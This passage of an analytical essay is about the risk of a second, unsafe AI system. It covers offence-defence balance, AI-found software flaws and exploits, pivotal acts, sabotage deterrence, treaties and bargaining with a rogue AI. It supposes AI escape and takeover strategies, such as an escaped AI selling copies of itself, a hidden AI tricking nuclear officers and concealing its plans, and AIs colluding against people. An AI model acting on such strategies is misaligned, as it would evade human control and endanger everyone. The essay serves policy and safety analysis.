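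Someone who counts only money and computers can also underestimate a newcomer. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) compares an AI that escapes from its developer to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. Even if the employee's money doubled every year relative to the fund's, it would take 13 years to catch up. But an employee who knows the fund's trading strategies can sell them. An escaped AI could likewise sell copies of itself to a competitor. In an example where the AI cost a trillion dollars to train, Xu and Shulman estimate that the copies might be worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion. A second system that escaped from its own developer could do the same.

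Commenting on Xu and Shulman's post, Donald Hobson objected to treating resources as a fixed quantity that an AI can gain only slowly. An AI without nuclear weapons might still trick the officers who control them. A majority can guard against tricks and theft only if it knows it has an opponent. Taylor's proof assumes that the majority knows the other side's strategy, but a small, hidden AI might not reveal its strategy until it attacks.

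A large majority protects least against an AI that can destroy everything. In the last row of the table, the safe side loses half of its expected share, whether it started with 50% or 99%. The 99 groups could each make a pathogen as deadly as the newcomer's, but that wouldn't save anybody. They would have to stop the newcomer from releasing its pathogen or survive the release, and strategy-stealing doesn't guarantee either.

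## Whether one attacker can beat many defenders

How hard it is to prevent or survive a catastrophic attack depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with how easy it is to defend. In cybersecurity, where both sides already use AI, neither has gained a clear advantage. Biology probably favours the attacker more than cybersecurity does.

### What the balance measures

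*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) expresses the balance as the ratio of what the defender spends to the least an attacker would have to spend to succeed. If an attacker needs at least $1 million to beat defences worth $10 million, the ratio is 10. A higher ratio means that attacking is easier. Spending can also be measured in soldiers, missiles or computing power.

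The balance between attack and defense depends on the kind of conflict. Two countries may find it easy to spy on each other but almost impossible to conquer each other. For the second system problem, the relevant attacks are those that do irreversible harm.

In the catastrophe version of the argument, even a weak second system can succeed if defenders must outspend attackers by a high ratio. Suppose an unsafe system controls 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on an attack. If everyone else spent everything on defence, the attack would work only if the ratio was at least 99. But people also have to pay for food, schools and hospitals. If they spent only 1% of their resources on defence, the attack would work at a ratio of 1.

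### More spending on both sides

Some definitions of the balance imply that the ratio stays the same at every level of spending, so if $3 million beats $1 million, $6 million beats $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio often changes. In their models of invasions and cyberattacks, more spending on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

A wall along half a border is nearly useless, because an invader can walk around it. Doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it much more than twice as effective. In 1940 Germany went around the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications that France hadn't extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, France might have done better.

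The cyberattack model works in a similar way. A program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* at random and the defender finds and fixes *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, which on average number

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

With 1,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 |
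| 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra searching gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has few left to use. A large advantage in resources helps the defender even more. If there are 1,000 flaws and the attacker finds 10 while the defender finds 990, the attacker can use an average of 0.1 flaws.

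The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the defender fixes each flaw as soon as it finds it, though this last assumption is badly wrong.

Defence doesn't always catch up, because some targets are impossible to cover completely. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, 4% of the missiles get through, which is 0.4 missiles out of 10 but 40 out of 1,000, even though the ship fires 100 times as many interceptors at the larger attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better than interceptors, because they could hover around a target and fill the space. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

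### A hundred ways in

An attacker can choose among many routes, and a defender has to guard them all. If there are 100 independent routes and the defender blocks each one 99% of the time, the chance of blocking all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

That calculation gives the attacker a free try at every route, with a single barrier on each. Changing these assumptions makes a large difference:

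| Situation | Chance that every attempt fails |
|---|---|
| One barrier on each of 100 routes | 37% |
| A second, independent barrier stops 90% of what passes the first | 90% |
| A second barrier stops only half of what passes the first | 61% |
| The defender has a 10% chance of catching the attacker after each failure | 91% |
| The attacker can make only ten attempts | 90% |
| Ten separate attackers face the two barriers with the 90% backup | 37% |

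Catching the attacker helps so much because each try has a 1% chance of succeeding and about a 10% chance of getting the attacker stopped for good. The attacker therefore succeeds before being caught only about one time in eleven.

A second barrier is much less useful if it shares the first one's weaknesses. Two safety filters based on the same AI model might miss the same dangerous request.

Limits on the number of attempts may also be weaker than they look. An AI that has a copy of the defender's software can practise in private until it finds an attack that works, and the defender sees only the final attempt. Catching an attacker after it has released a pathogen does not stop the infections.

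But most attacks take several steps, and the defender has to stop only one of them. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs knowledge, materials, a laboratory and time. If the authorities have an even chance of noticing at each of five steps, the attack gets through only 3% of the time.

### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects good AIs to stop bad ones. He has compared this to the way police and armies deal with dangerous people.

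Safe systems could have several advantages over a newcomer. They may be far more numerous and have much more computing power to prepare defences. If they came first, their owners could warn others about dangers, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses. A government that supported them could require companies to install updates and laboratories to check their customers.

These advantages are large when an attack takes a long time or does limited damage. The police don't prevent every murder, but society survives because one murderer can't kill everybody. If a single attack could kill most people, good AIs would need to stop nearly every attempt.

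In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means deliberately developing technologies that make defence easier, such as systems that clean indoor air and more secure software. He gave Switzerland as an example of a place that is easy to defend, thanks to its mountains. Buterin doesn't assume that defenders will win by default. On this view, people can shift the balance towards defenders, but somebody has to pay for the protection before an attack.

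### Advantages of the attacker

The attacker chooses when and where to strike. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies misled Germany about the location, so the German army had to spread its forces along the coast while the Allies could concentrate theirs on five beaches. An AI could similarly prepare one attack while its opponents guard against dozens.

An attacker without a safe system's scruples or legal limits can also use a weapon that spreads out of control.

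Human institutions can cancel out much of a defensive AI's speed. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, in December. Testing and manufacturing took most of the time in between, so a faster design would hardly have helped.

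Physical protection is expensive because everybody needs it. At $100 per person, protecting everyone in the world would cost about $800 billion, while the attacker might need only one laboratory. Controlling the few suppliers of dangerous materials could cost less, but only if defenders knew which materials an attacker needed.

### Alignment in a vulnerable world

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the AI safety field puts too much weight on alignment. He argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, is the power it gives, and that it matters less whether people or the machines themselves use that power.

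Nielsen starts from Bostrom's idea of a vulnerable world and asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill nearly everyone. Any such recipe would exist because of physics and biology, so aligning one AI with its owner would not remove it, and another AI could still find it. The knowledge needed to find it may also be hard to avoid, because the same science often has good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and electronics as well as to nuclear weapons.

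He also expects AIs without restrictions to be easier to build, because understanding the world as well as possible is a clear goal that a developer can test against reality, whereas safe behaviour depends on rules that people disagree about and keep changing. Armies and intelligence agencies are also unlikely to accept the limits placed on a consumer product.

Some people have already tried to bring about an apocalypse. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited more than 10,000 people, including trained scientists, and made chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people, but police reportedly found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill millions. Nielsen worries that AI could supply the competence such groups have mostly lacked.

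In his view, alignment work can even make things worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made ChatGPT much more pleasant to use, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build more powerful AI.

The best objection Nielsen considers is that people have other ways to protect themselves. They can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material and rely on the police, all with help from AI. Nielsen agrees that societies have handled thousands of inventions by dealing with problems as they came up, and he expects this to keep working for a while. He doubts it will work if AI improves faster than institutions can adapt. Experts can be badly wrong about sudden advances. Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

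Alignment still matters for defence, because an aligned AI can help people protect themselves, and trusting an unaligned one with vaccines or power grids would be reckless. Nielsen doesn't want researchers to abandon alignment. In a postscript, he compares it to a swimmer's arm strength, which is necessary but not enough to reach the Olympics. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much effort should go into everything besides alignment.

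The argument also depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists and has no affordable defence. Nielsen says nobody knows of one yet. One of his candidates is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. Many of the scientists who worked towards mirror bacteria have publicly stopped and explained the danger, so people can sometimes avoid a dangerous technology without first finding a defence.

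### AI on both sides of cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is one place to observe what happens when attackers and defenders both have capable AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU had recorded 97,664 new software flaws in 2026 as of 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI.

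People are fixing these flaws much more slowly than AI finds them. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives trusted defenders early access to its Mythos models. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and reports flaws to its maintainers. Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 possible flaws found by 2 November. The company had reported 5,087 of them and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight of those reported.

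VulnCheck gives a lower number. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The backlog is also growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that the total rose by 11,813 in about two months, while the ledger added only 15 fixes. Anthropic's own count of fixes rose by 208 over roughly the same period, so the ledger probably misses many, but 208 is still far fewer than 11,813.

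The share of flaws the defender fixes matters a great deal in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If both sides find all 1,000 flaws but the defender fixes only one in eight, the attacker can use 875 of them instead of none. At that rate, more searching always helps the attacker.

The backlog makes the danger look worse than it is, because many of the flaws are minor. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and confirmed six as minor flaws.

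The public ledger also covers only open-source software. It leaves out the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). These may be the majority, since The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) puts the project's total at at least 129,000 verified flaws. Outsiders can't tell how many of those the companies have fixed.

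Organisations that control their own software can fix security bugs quickly. Mozilla fixed 423 in its Firefox browser in April, after it got access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Open-source maintainers have fewer staff, if any. Anthropic's slowest step is having people check what the AI finds.

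### When a fix helps the attacker

Fixing a flaw can reveal it. Developers often publish a fix before users receive the update, so attackers may be able to work out the flaw from the fix and exploit it in the meantime.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available at the time. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power and took less than two days. Getting the whole experiment to work cost more than $100,000.

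Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, even though the researchers spent about $100,000 on them. With the same model, they therefore beat one well-run browser but not another. Mozilla has since fixed a flaw that the most recent attacks relied on, which should make new ones harder. Ament and colleagues recommend releasing fixes faster, but don't say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

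### The flaws that attackers use

Attackers use very few recorded security flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number recorded in the period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers used 14 of the 1,061 flaws discovered by AI, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for other flaws.

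If about half of 2025's flaws appeared in the first half of that year, 1.9% of that half-year's total would be roughly 460. On that estimate, the number of flaws that attackers used rose by less than a tenth over the year, while the number recorded rose by nearly half. This suggests that the increase in discoveries had not yet caused a similar increase in attacks.

The second half of 2026 may be worse. In November VulnCheck still put the share of flaws that attackers had used at about 1.4%, but the total number of flaws had passed 100,000. If it measured the share in the same way, attackers had used about 1,400 flaws by then, roughly 900 of them since June. The monthly rate would have more than doubled, from about 80 to about 200, even though the share held steady.

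Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) finds that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known use fell from 120 days to 80.

The percentage may be low more because attackers need only a few flaws than because the defences are good. A criminal with ten ways into a company has little use for an eleventh. Most criminals also want money, so they have no reason to disable every hospital at once. An AI that wanted to do as much damage as possible might use many flaws together, and we can't tell from ordinary crime how well defenders would cope.

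### From software to biology and war

Software fixes are unusually easy to distribute. Once somebody has written one, a company can send it to a billion devices in a few days at almost no extra cost. Nobody can update human bodies that way. Many victims of cyberattacks can also restore their data from backups, whereas deaths are irreversible.

Covering every route of attack is also harder with pathogens than with software. A program has a limited number of flaws, while the number of possible pathogens is enormous. A vaccine usually protects against only one or a few related pathogens, so defenders could not prepare vaccines for them all. Masks, air filters and ultraviolet lamps are more promising because they work against many airborne pathogens, including ones nobody has seen before.

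In other ways, biology is harder for the attacker. An AI can test a cyberattack thousands of times a day on copies of the target, whereas a pathogen has to be grown in a laboratory, and a few experiments don't show how it would spread among people. Its maker also needs equipment and materials from suppliers. Better models could reduce the number of experiments needed, but probably not to zero.

Cyber evidence applies only partly to biology. It shows that AI can find weaknesses faster than institutions deal with them, and the institutions that handle biological threats are generally slower than those in cybersecurity. But it provides little evidence about how easily an AI could make a pathogen that kills most people.

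War depends more on factories, so a newcomer would need years to build an army to match a major power's, and satellites would probably detect the buildup. The newcomer would do better to take over existing weapons, so defense again depends on cybersecurity and on the people who control those weapons. Nuclear-armed countries also deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, but those threats would have little effect on an AI that didn't care about its own survival.

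### What a few months are worth

Developers of the most capable models can give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that this head start lasted about five months, until the similarly capable GLM-5.3 arrived. That roughly matches the measured lag of open-weight models in cyber capabilities. Z.ai had delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

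The value of those months depends on how fast defenders can fix things. If they fix a share *f* of the remaining flaws every month, the share left after *H* months is

(1 − *f*)^*H*.

After five months, an organisation that fixes half of its remaining flaws each month has 3% left, while one that fixes 5% of them each month has 77% left. The same head start therefore probably helped Mozilla a lot but did very little for an open-source project with one overworked volunteer.

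Defenders could get a head start with each generation of models, as long as followers stay several months behind and leading developers keep sharing new models with them early. Defenders would have to use each head start before the next follower caught up. A single leap in ability, or an unsafe leading developer, could end this advantage.

Months of warning are less useful against a pathogen unless people spend them preparing. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. An outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days, so people would need some other protection while they waited. Five months' warning might be enough to fill warehouses with masks, but putting better air filters in every school and office would take longer, so that work would have to start before anybody knew that a dangerous system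 was coming.

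## Ways to prevent or stop a second system

People would depend less on defences if they could prevent anyone from building a dangerous second system, or stop one soon after it was built. Most proposals for this require either one power strong enough to impose its decision on everyone else, or cooperation between countries that don't trust each other.

### Local and global solutions

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes measures that make one AI safe from measures that ensure no AI anywhere is dangerous. Aligning or boxing an AI is a local solution. It becomes global only if something extends its effect to all AI, such as a treaty requiring everyone to use the same method or a first AI powerful enough to prevent all others.

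"Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem" sorts global solutions into four groups: nobody builds advanced AI, one AI prevents others from being built, many AIs keep one another in check, or people become part of AI themselves, for example through brain implants. The technology for merging people with AI is still a long way off, so most of the debate is about the other three.

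| Option | Premise it would remove |
|---|---|
| The leader stops all other developers | Others can build a similar AI |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects | They can do so soon |
| Countries agree on limits | They can do so at all, or soon |
| The leader shares its safety methods | At least one later system will be unsafe |
| Many AIs police one another | An unsafe AI can do irreversible harm before anyone stops it |
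| A safe AI bargains with an unsafe one | An unsafe AI can do irreversible harm before anyone stops it |

To test these options on a difficult case, suppose one developer has a safe advanced AI and a rival in another country is four months behind. Nobody outside that country can check whether the rival's system will be safe.

Sharing safety methods is the least aggressive option. Turchin and colleagues suggest selling them as a product with customer support, since any sensible developer wants an AI that follows instructions. But a rival might suspect that a competitor's software contains a back door. Even a rival that used the methods correctly could still give its obedient AI a dangerous goal.

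### A leader that stops everyone else

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term *pivotal act* for an action a first developer could take with its AI to keep later developers from destroying the world. In 2021 he expected the period when only a few groups had AGI to last between three months and two years, even if things went unusually well. After that, too many groups would have it for all of them to be careful.

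His usual example is an AI that builds tiny self-replicating machines and uses them only to melt all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this plan, but chose it as an example because it would be powerful enough to work. He concedes that nothing so drastic is politically acceptable. He also thinks people have no equivalent option without advanced AI, because if they had one, they could use it today.

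The hard part is building an AI that can do this much without doing anything worse. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested a system that only writes plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky replied that a very small change would turn such a planner into an AI that acts on its plans. People would also struggle to check its plans, because hardly anyone could tell from a blueprint what a new kind of microscopic machine would do.

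The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed a guardian called an AI Nanny. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance and control many robots. It would keep order while people worked out how to build something better. Critics answered that making it safe would require solving almost all the problems of making a self-improving AI safe. The restrictions that kept it safe might also make it too weak to keep order. A milder kind of guardian would let others build AIs and intervene only when one started to become dangerous, but it would have to react very quickly.

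Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argued in 2022 that even planning a pivotal act does harm. Governments and other developers have good reason to distrust a company that intends to force its decision on the world, so they may race against it or try to shut it down. Critch would rather developers use early AI systems to demonstrate the danger, so that many institutions could openly bring AI hardware under control.

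Other countries may also see the guardian as a weapon. Turchin and colleagues note that if an American AI shut down a Chinese project, this could count as an act of war under international law. China might attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, as soon as it learned of the plan. They compare this to the strategist Herman Kahn's warning that building a doomsday bomb could provoke an enemy even more than a nuclear attack would. Successful alignment wouldn't remove this problem, since an AI that perfectly served one government's aims would still frighten people who opposed those aims.

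In the test case, the two sides would look much alike to each other, because neither can check whether the other's AI is safe. The rival knows only that a foreign country will soon have a machine that can disable the rival's computers, and that the machine's owners call it safe. The leader has little time to reassure anyone. If it needs three of its four months to test the guardian, it has one month to decide whether to attack a project that might be harmless.

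The guardian's work also gets harder as AI gets cheaper to build. Suppose a dangerous system costs $10 billion to build now, and the cost falls by two thirds each year. It would cost about $41 million after five years and about $170,000 after ten. At first the guardian has to watch a few dozen data centres, but later it may have to watch every university and small business. Whoever controls the guardian would then control the most complete surveillance system in history.

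*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast of how AI might develop, describes one way to limit such power. A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials controls the leading AI, and all its members can read one another's conversations with it. This makes it hard for one member to plot against the others, but does much less to protect everyone else from the committee.

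### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949. It knew that the Soviet Union wanted them too, but never attacked it.

According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. Historians disagree about whether he wanted an attack or only the threat of one.

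The American government tried to reach an agreement instead. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would punish violators, and no country would be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the plan failed.

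The American nuclear monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, which might not have been enough to defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun western Europe. Many Americans would have found an unprovoked attack repugnant. The government also thought it had more time. In 1949 the CIA estimated that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, and it repeated that estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the first Soviet test.

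A leader in AI could hesitate for the same reasons. It might doubt that it would win, be reluctant to cause harm, or misjudge how close its rival was. Its lead could also be much shorter than four years. But an advanced AI might be able to disable a rival's chips without killing anyone, which would make acting far easier than it would have been for President Truman.

Later cases are mixed. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed centrifuges in Iran. Iraq, Syria and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the rival in the test case can, the leader is probably less likely to act.

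### Threats of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival countries to stop each other from building a superintelligence. A rival's superintelligence is a threat whether the rival controls it or loses control of it, so each country has a reason to sabotage any project that gets close. If all of them know this, none should try to build one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the major AI powers.

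They list possible actions in order of severity:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn what it is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training, so that the finished model is disappointing, or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Armed forces strike the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

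Protecting a large project from all this would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the data centre during construction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a standoff based on threats of sabotage would take work to keep stable. It recommends that countries make clear which actions would provoke which responses, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war, and that they build data centres far from cities. Inspections, perhaps by AIs that report only whether a site is breaking the rules, would help countries tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Governments would also have to keep advanced chips away from terrorists, whom threats may not deter.

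In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that MAIM is already in force. It works only if every country believes that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, would attack to prevent it, and would either succeed or start a total war. North Korea gambled, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. The point at which an AI project becomes intolerable is also much vaguer than a nuclear test, so governments will be tempted to pretend that no project has reached it.

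Deterrence is even harder when a country expects to gain enough from superintelligence. Suppose a country values superintelligence at 100 and its project costs 10. If sabotage only makes the project fail, the country should go ahead unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90%. If its rivals would also cause damage worth 50 elsewhere whenever they sabotaged the project, the threshold falls to 60%. Threats against other targets make deterrence stronger, but they also make a wider war more likely.

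Mowshowitz isn't sure that sabotage could delay a project even by months, or that such a delay would achieve much. He expects sabotage by insiders to become less effective as AIs do more of the work and check it for errors.

In the test case, even a short delay could matter a great deal, but it might set back the leader instead of the rival. The rival has the stronger reason to attack, because a four-month delay would erase the leader's advantage. MAIM gives countries a reason to stop whichever project looks most threatening, which may well be the safe one. It also works only while advanced AI needs enormous data centres that spies and satellites can find.

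A leading lab's closest rival is likely to be in the same country, so threats between countries won't stop it, but the government can do so by law. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the US president shuts down the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to the leader, raising the leader's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. This removes several possible second systems, but it leaves the country dependent on one project being safe.

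### Limits that countries agree on

*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* says mutual sabotage would be a "profoundly uneasy balance" and calls instead for an agreement between the US and Chinese governments. Most proposals of this kind rely on controlling computing power, because it is easier to count chips than to track ideas.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, while allowing powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. Developers would have to report how much computing power they use, and governments would set hard caps on the amount used to train and run a model. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would be liable for the harm it did, even if they had not been negligent. Aguirre thinks this is enforceable because only a handful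 of companies make the specialised chips, and they could build some of the limits into the hardware.

Inspectors could also use signal delays to locate chips. A chip can exchange signals with several computers at known locations and measure the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, if a reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip and the computer must be less than 300 km apart. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to locate chips to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to tell which country they are in.

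But Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary pause. Armies want some of the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. *AI 2027* describes four ways to check:

- Intelligence agencies look for large training runs, though a country might hide one from them.
- Both countries switch off their AI chips and inspectors confirm it. This is the most reliable method and extremely costly.
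- Tamper-resistant devices on registered chips report what the chips are doing. Each side helps design the devices and watches their installation.
- AI lie detectors question officials about cheating. The technology doesn't work well yet, and politicians have obvious reasons to dislike it.

In the story, both countries work on this technology but reach no agreement. Neither wants to appear to give in, and neither is convinced that the devices would detect cheating.

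A treaty can tolerate more cheating if AIs do all the research than if people do it. *AI 2027* assumes that a hidden cluster with 5% of the previous computing power could do research about 5% as fast, which is reasonable if AIs do all the research. At that rate, the rival in the test case would need almost seven years to make up its four-month lag, even if everyone else stopped. If people do the research and need computing power only for experiments, the square-root formula used earlier for research progress gives a rate of about 22%, and the rival would catch up in 18 months. Inspectors would then have to find hidden clusters within about a year.

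A fixed cap on computing power also gets weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose regulators set it at a hundredth of the computing power that a dangerous system needs, and better algorithms cut that requirement to a third every year. The cap would stop working after a little over four years. Regulators would have to either keep lowering it, which would eventually affect ordinary computers, or restrict research on algorithms. Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, and a government that tried to restrict it would need to know a lot about what its scientists were working on.

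Earlier treaties give some reason for hope. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites several precedents. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons and got access to civilian nuclear power in return. A treaty on superintelligence could similarly offer safe AI tools to countries that gave up building their own frontier systems. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which was easier because industry could replace them. But the treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

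Of these options, only a treaty with inspections could establish whether the rival's AI is safe, which is the central question in the test case. But inspectors would need a reliable way to measure safety, which doesn't exist yet, so they could more easily confirm that a project had stopped than that it was safe. Four months is also very little time to negotiate a treaty. The 1972 treaty on missile defence took two and a half years to negotiate, so countries would need to have an AI treaty ready before anyone was close to a dangerous system.

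Some of the people behind *AI 2027* now recommend such a deal. Rodriguez and Cox describe their newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China ban runaway self-improvement and verify the ban. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious work on alignment. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but slowly. Larsen, a supporter of the plan, wanted the change to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

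Governments are discussing much weaker measures. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

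The test case lacks independent checks, so the compact could help if the rival's government really allowed them. But the four aims include no limit on computing power or on what an AI may be able to do, and no penalty for refusing an inspection.

### AIs that police one another

Another idea is to let many AIs exist and have them stop any that become dangerous. Turchin and colleagues compare this to the immune system, which usually destroys a cancerous cell before it can multiply. Together, the AIs would be more intelligent than any one of them, so they could restrain a rogue AI as long as it hadn't grown too far. Their goals would also differ, so a mistake in one AI's goals wouldn't decide everyone's future.

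AIs could watch data centres and laboratories and intervene before an attack. This policing resembles Yann LeCun's hope that good AIs will stop bad ones, but it would start earlier. The AIs would need to cooperate, settle their own conflicts peacefully and see almost everything that anyone did with a powerful computer.

Turchin and colleagues describe an open network of developers who share their ideas, data and results. No member could get far ahead without the others noticing, and outsiders would fall behind because they lacked the shared knowledge. But an outsider could use whatever the network published and give nothing back. Openness might also speed up dangerous research, and a single AI might make a deadly virus before the network could react.

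Adding more AIs helps only if they don't all miss the same things. Ten AIs that each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a hidden project will all miss it about one time in a thousand, while ten copies of one model with the same blind spot will all miss it half the time. Copies might also find it easier to work together against people. A network of different models from different developers is safer in both respects, but it requires competitors to give one another's AIs access to their data centres.

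In the test case, the network can inspect the rival only if the rival's government lets it in. If the government does, the four-month gap between the leader and the rival could be an advantage. Unless AI is improving very fast, the leader won't be much more capable than the rival after so short a time, and several slightly weaker AIs might together be able to restrain either of them.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes an even closer race, with two strong American competitors only one month behind the leader. In an online discussion of the scenario, one reader expects the AIs to make a treaty and enforce it with a robotic police force controlled by a new AI. The network would then have a single AI at its centre, and if that AI had the wrong goals, people would be no safer than with a badly designed guardian.

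### A bargain with the unsafe system

If nobody can prevent the unsafe system, the safe side could offer it a share of the world's resources in return for peace. Suppose the safe side would win a war with probability *w*, and the war would destroy a share *d* of everything worth having. The unsafe AI can then expect (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*) from fighting, and the safe side *w*(1 − *d*). Both prefer a deal in which the unsafe AI gets a share *x*, as long as

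(1 − *w*)(1 − *d*) < *x* < 1 − *w*(1 − *d*).

If the safe side has an 80% chance of winning and the war would destroy 30% of everything, giving the unsafe AI any share between 14% and 44% is better for both sides than fighting. The range gets wider as war gets more destructive. An unsafe AI that didn't mind the destruction would demand at least 20%, its chance of winning, while a cautious one might accept less than 14% to avoid the risk of fighting.

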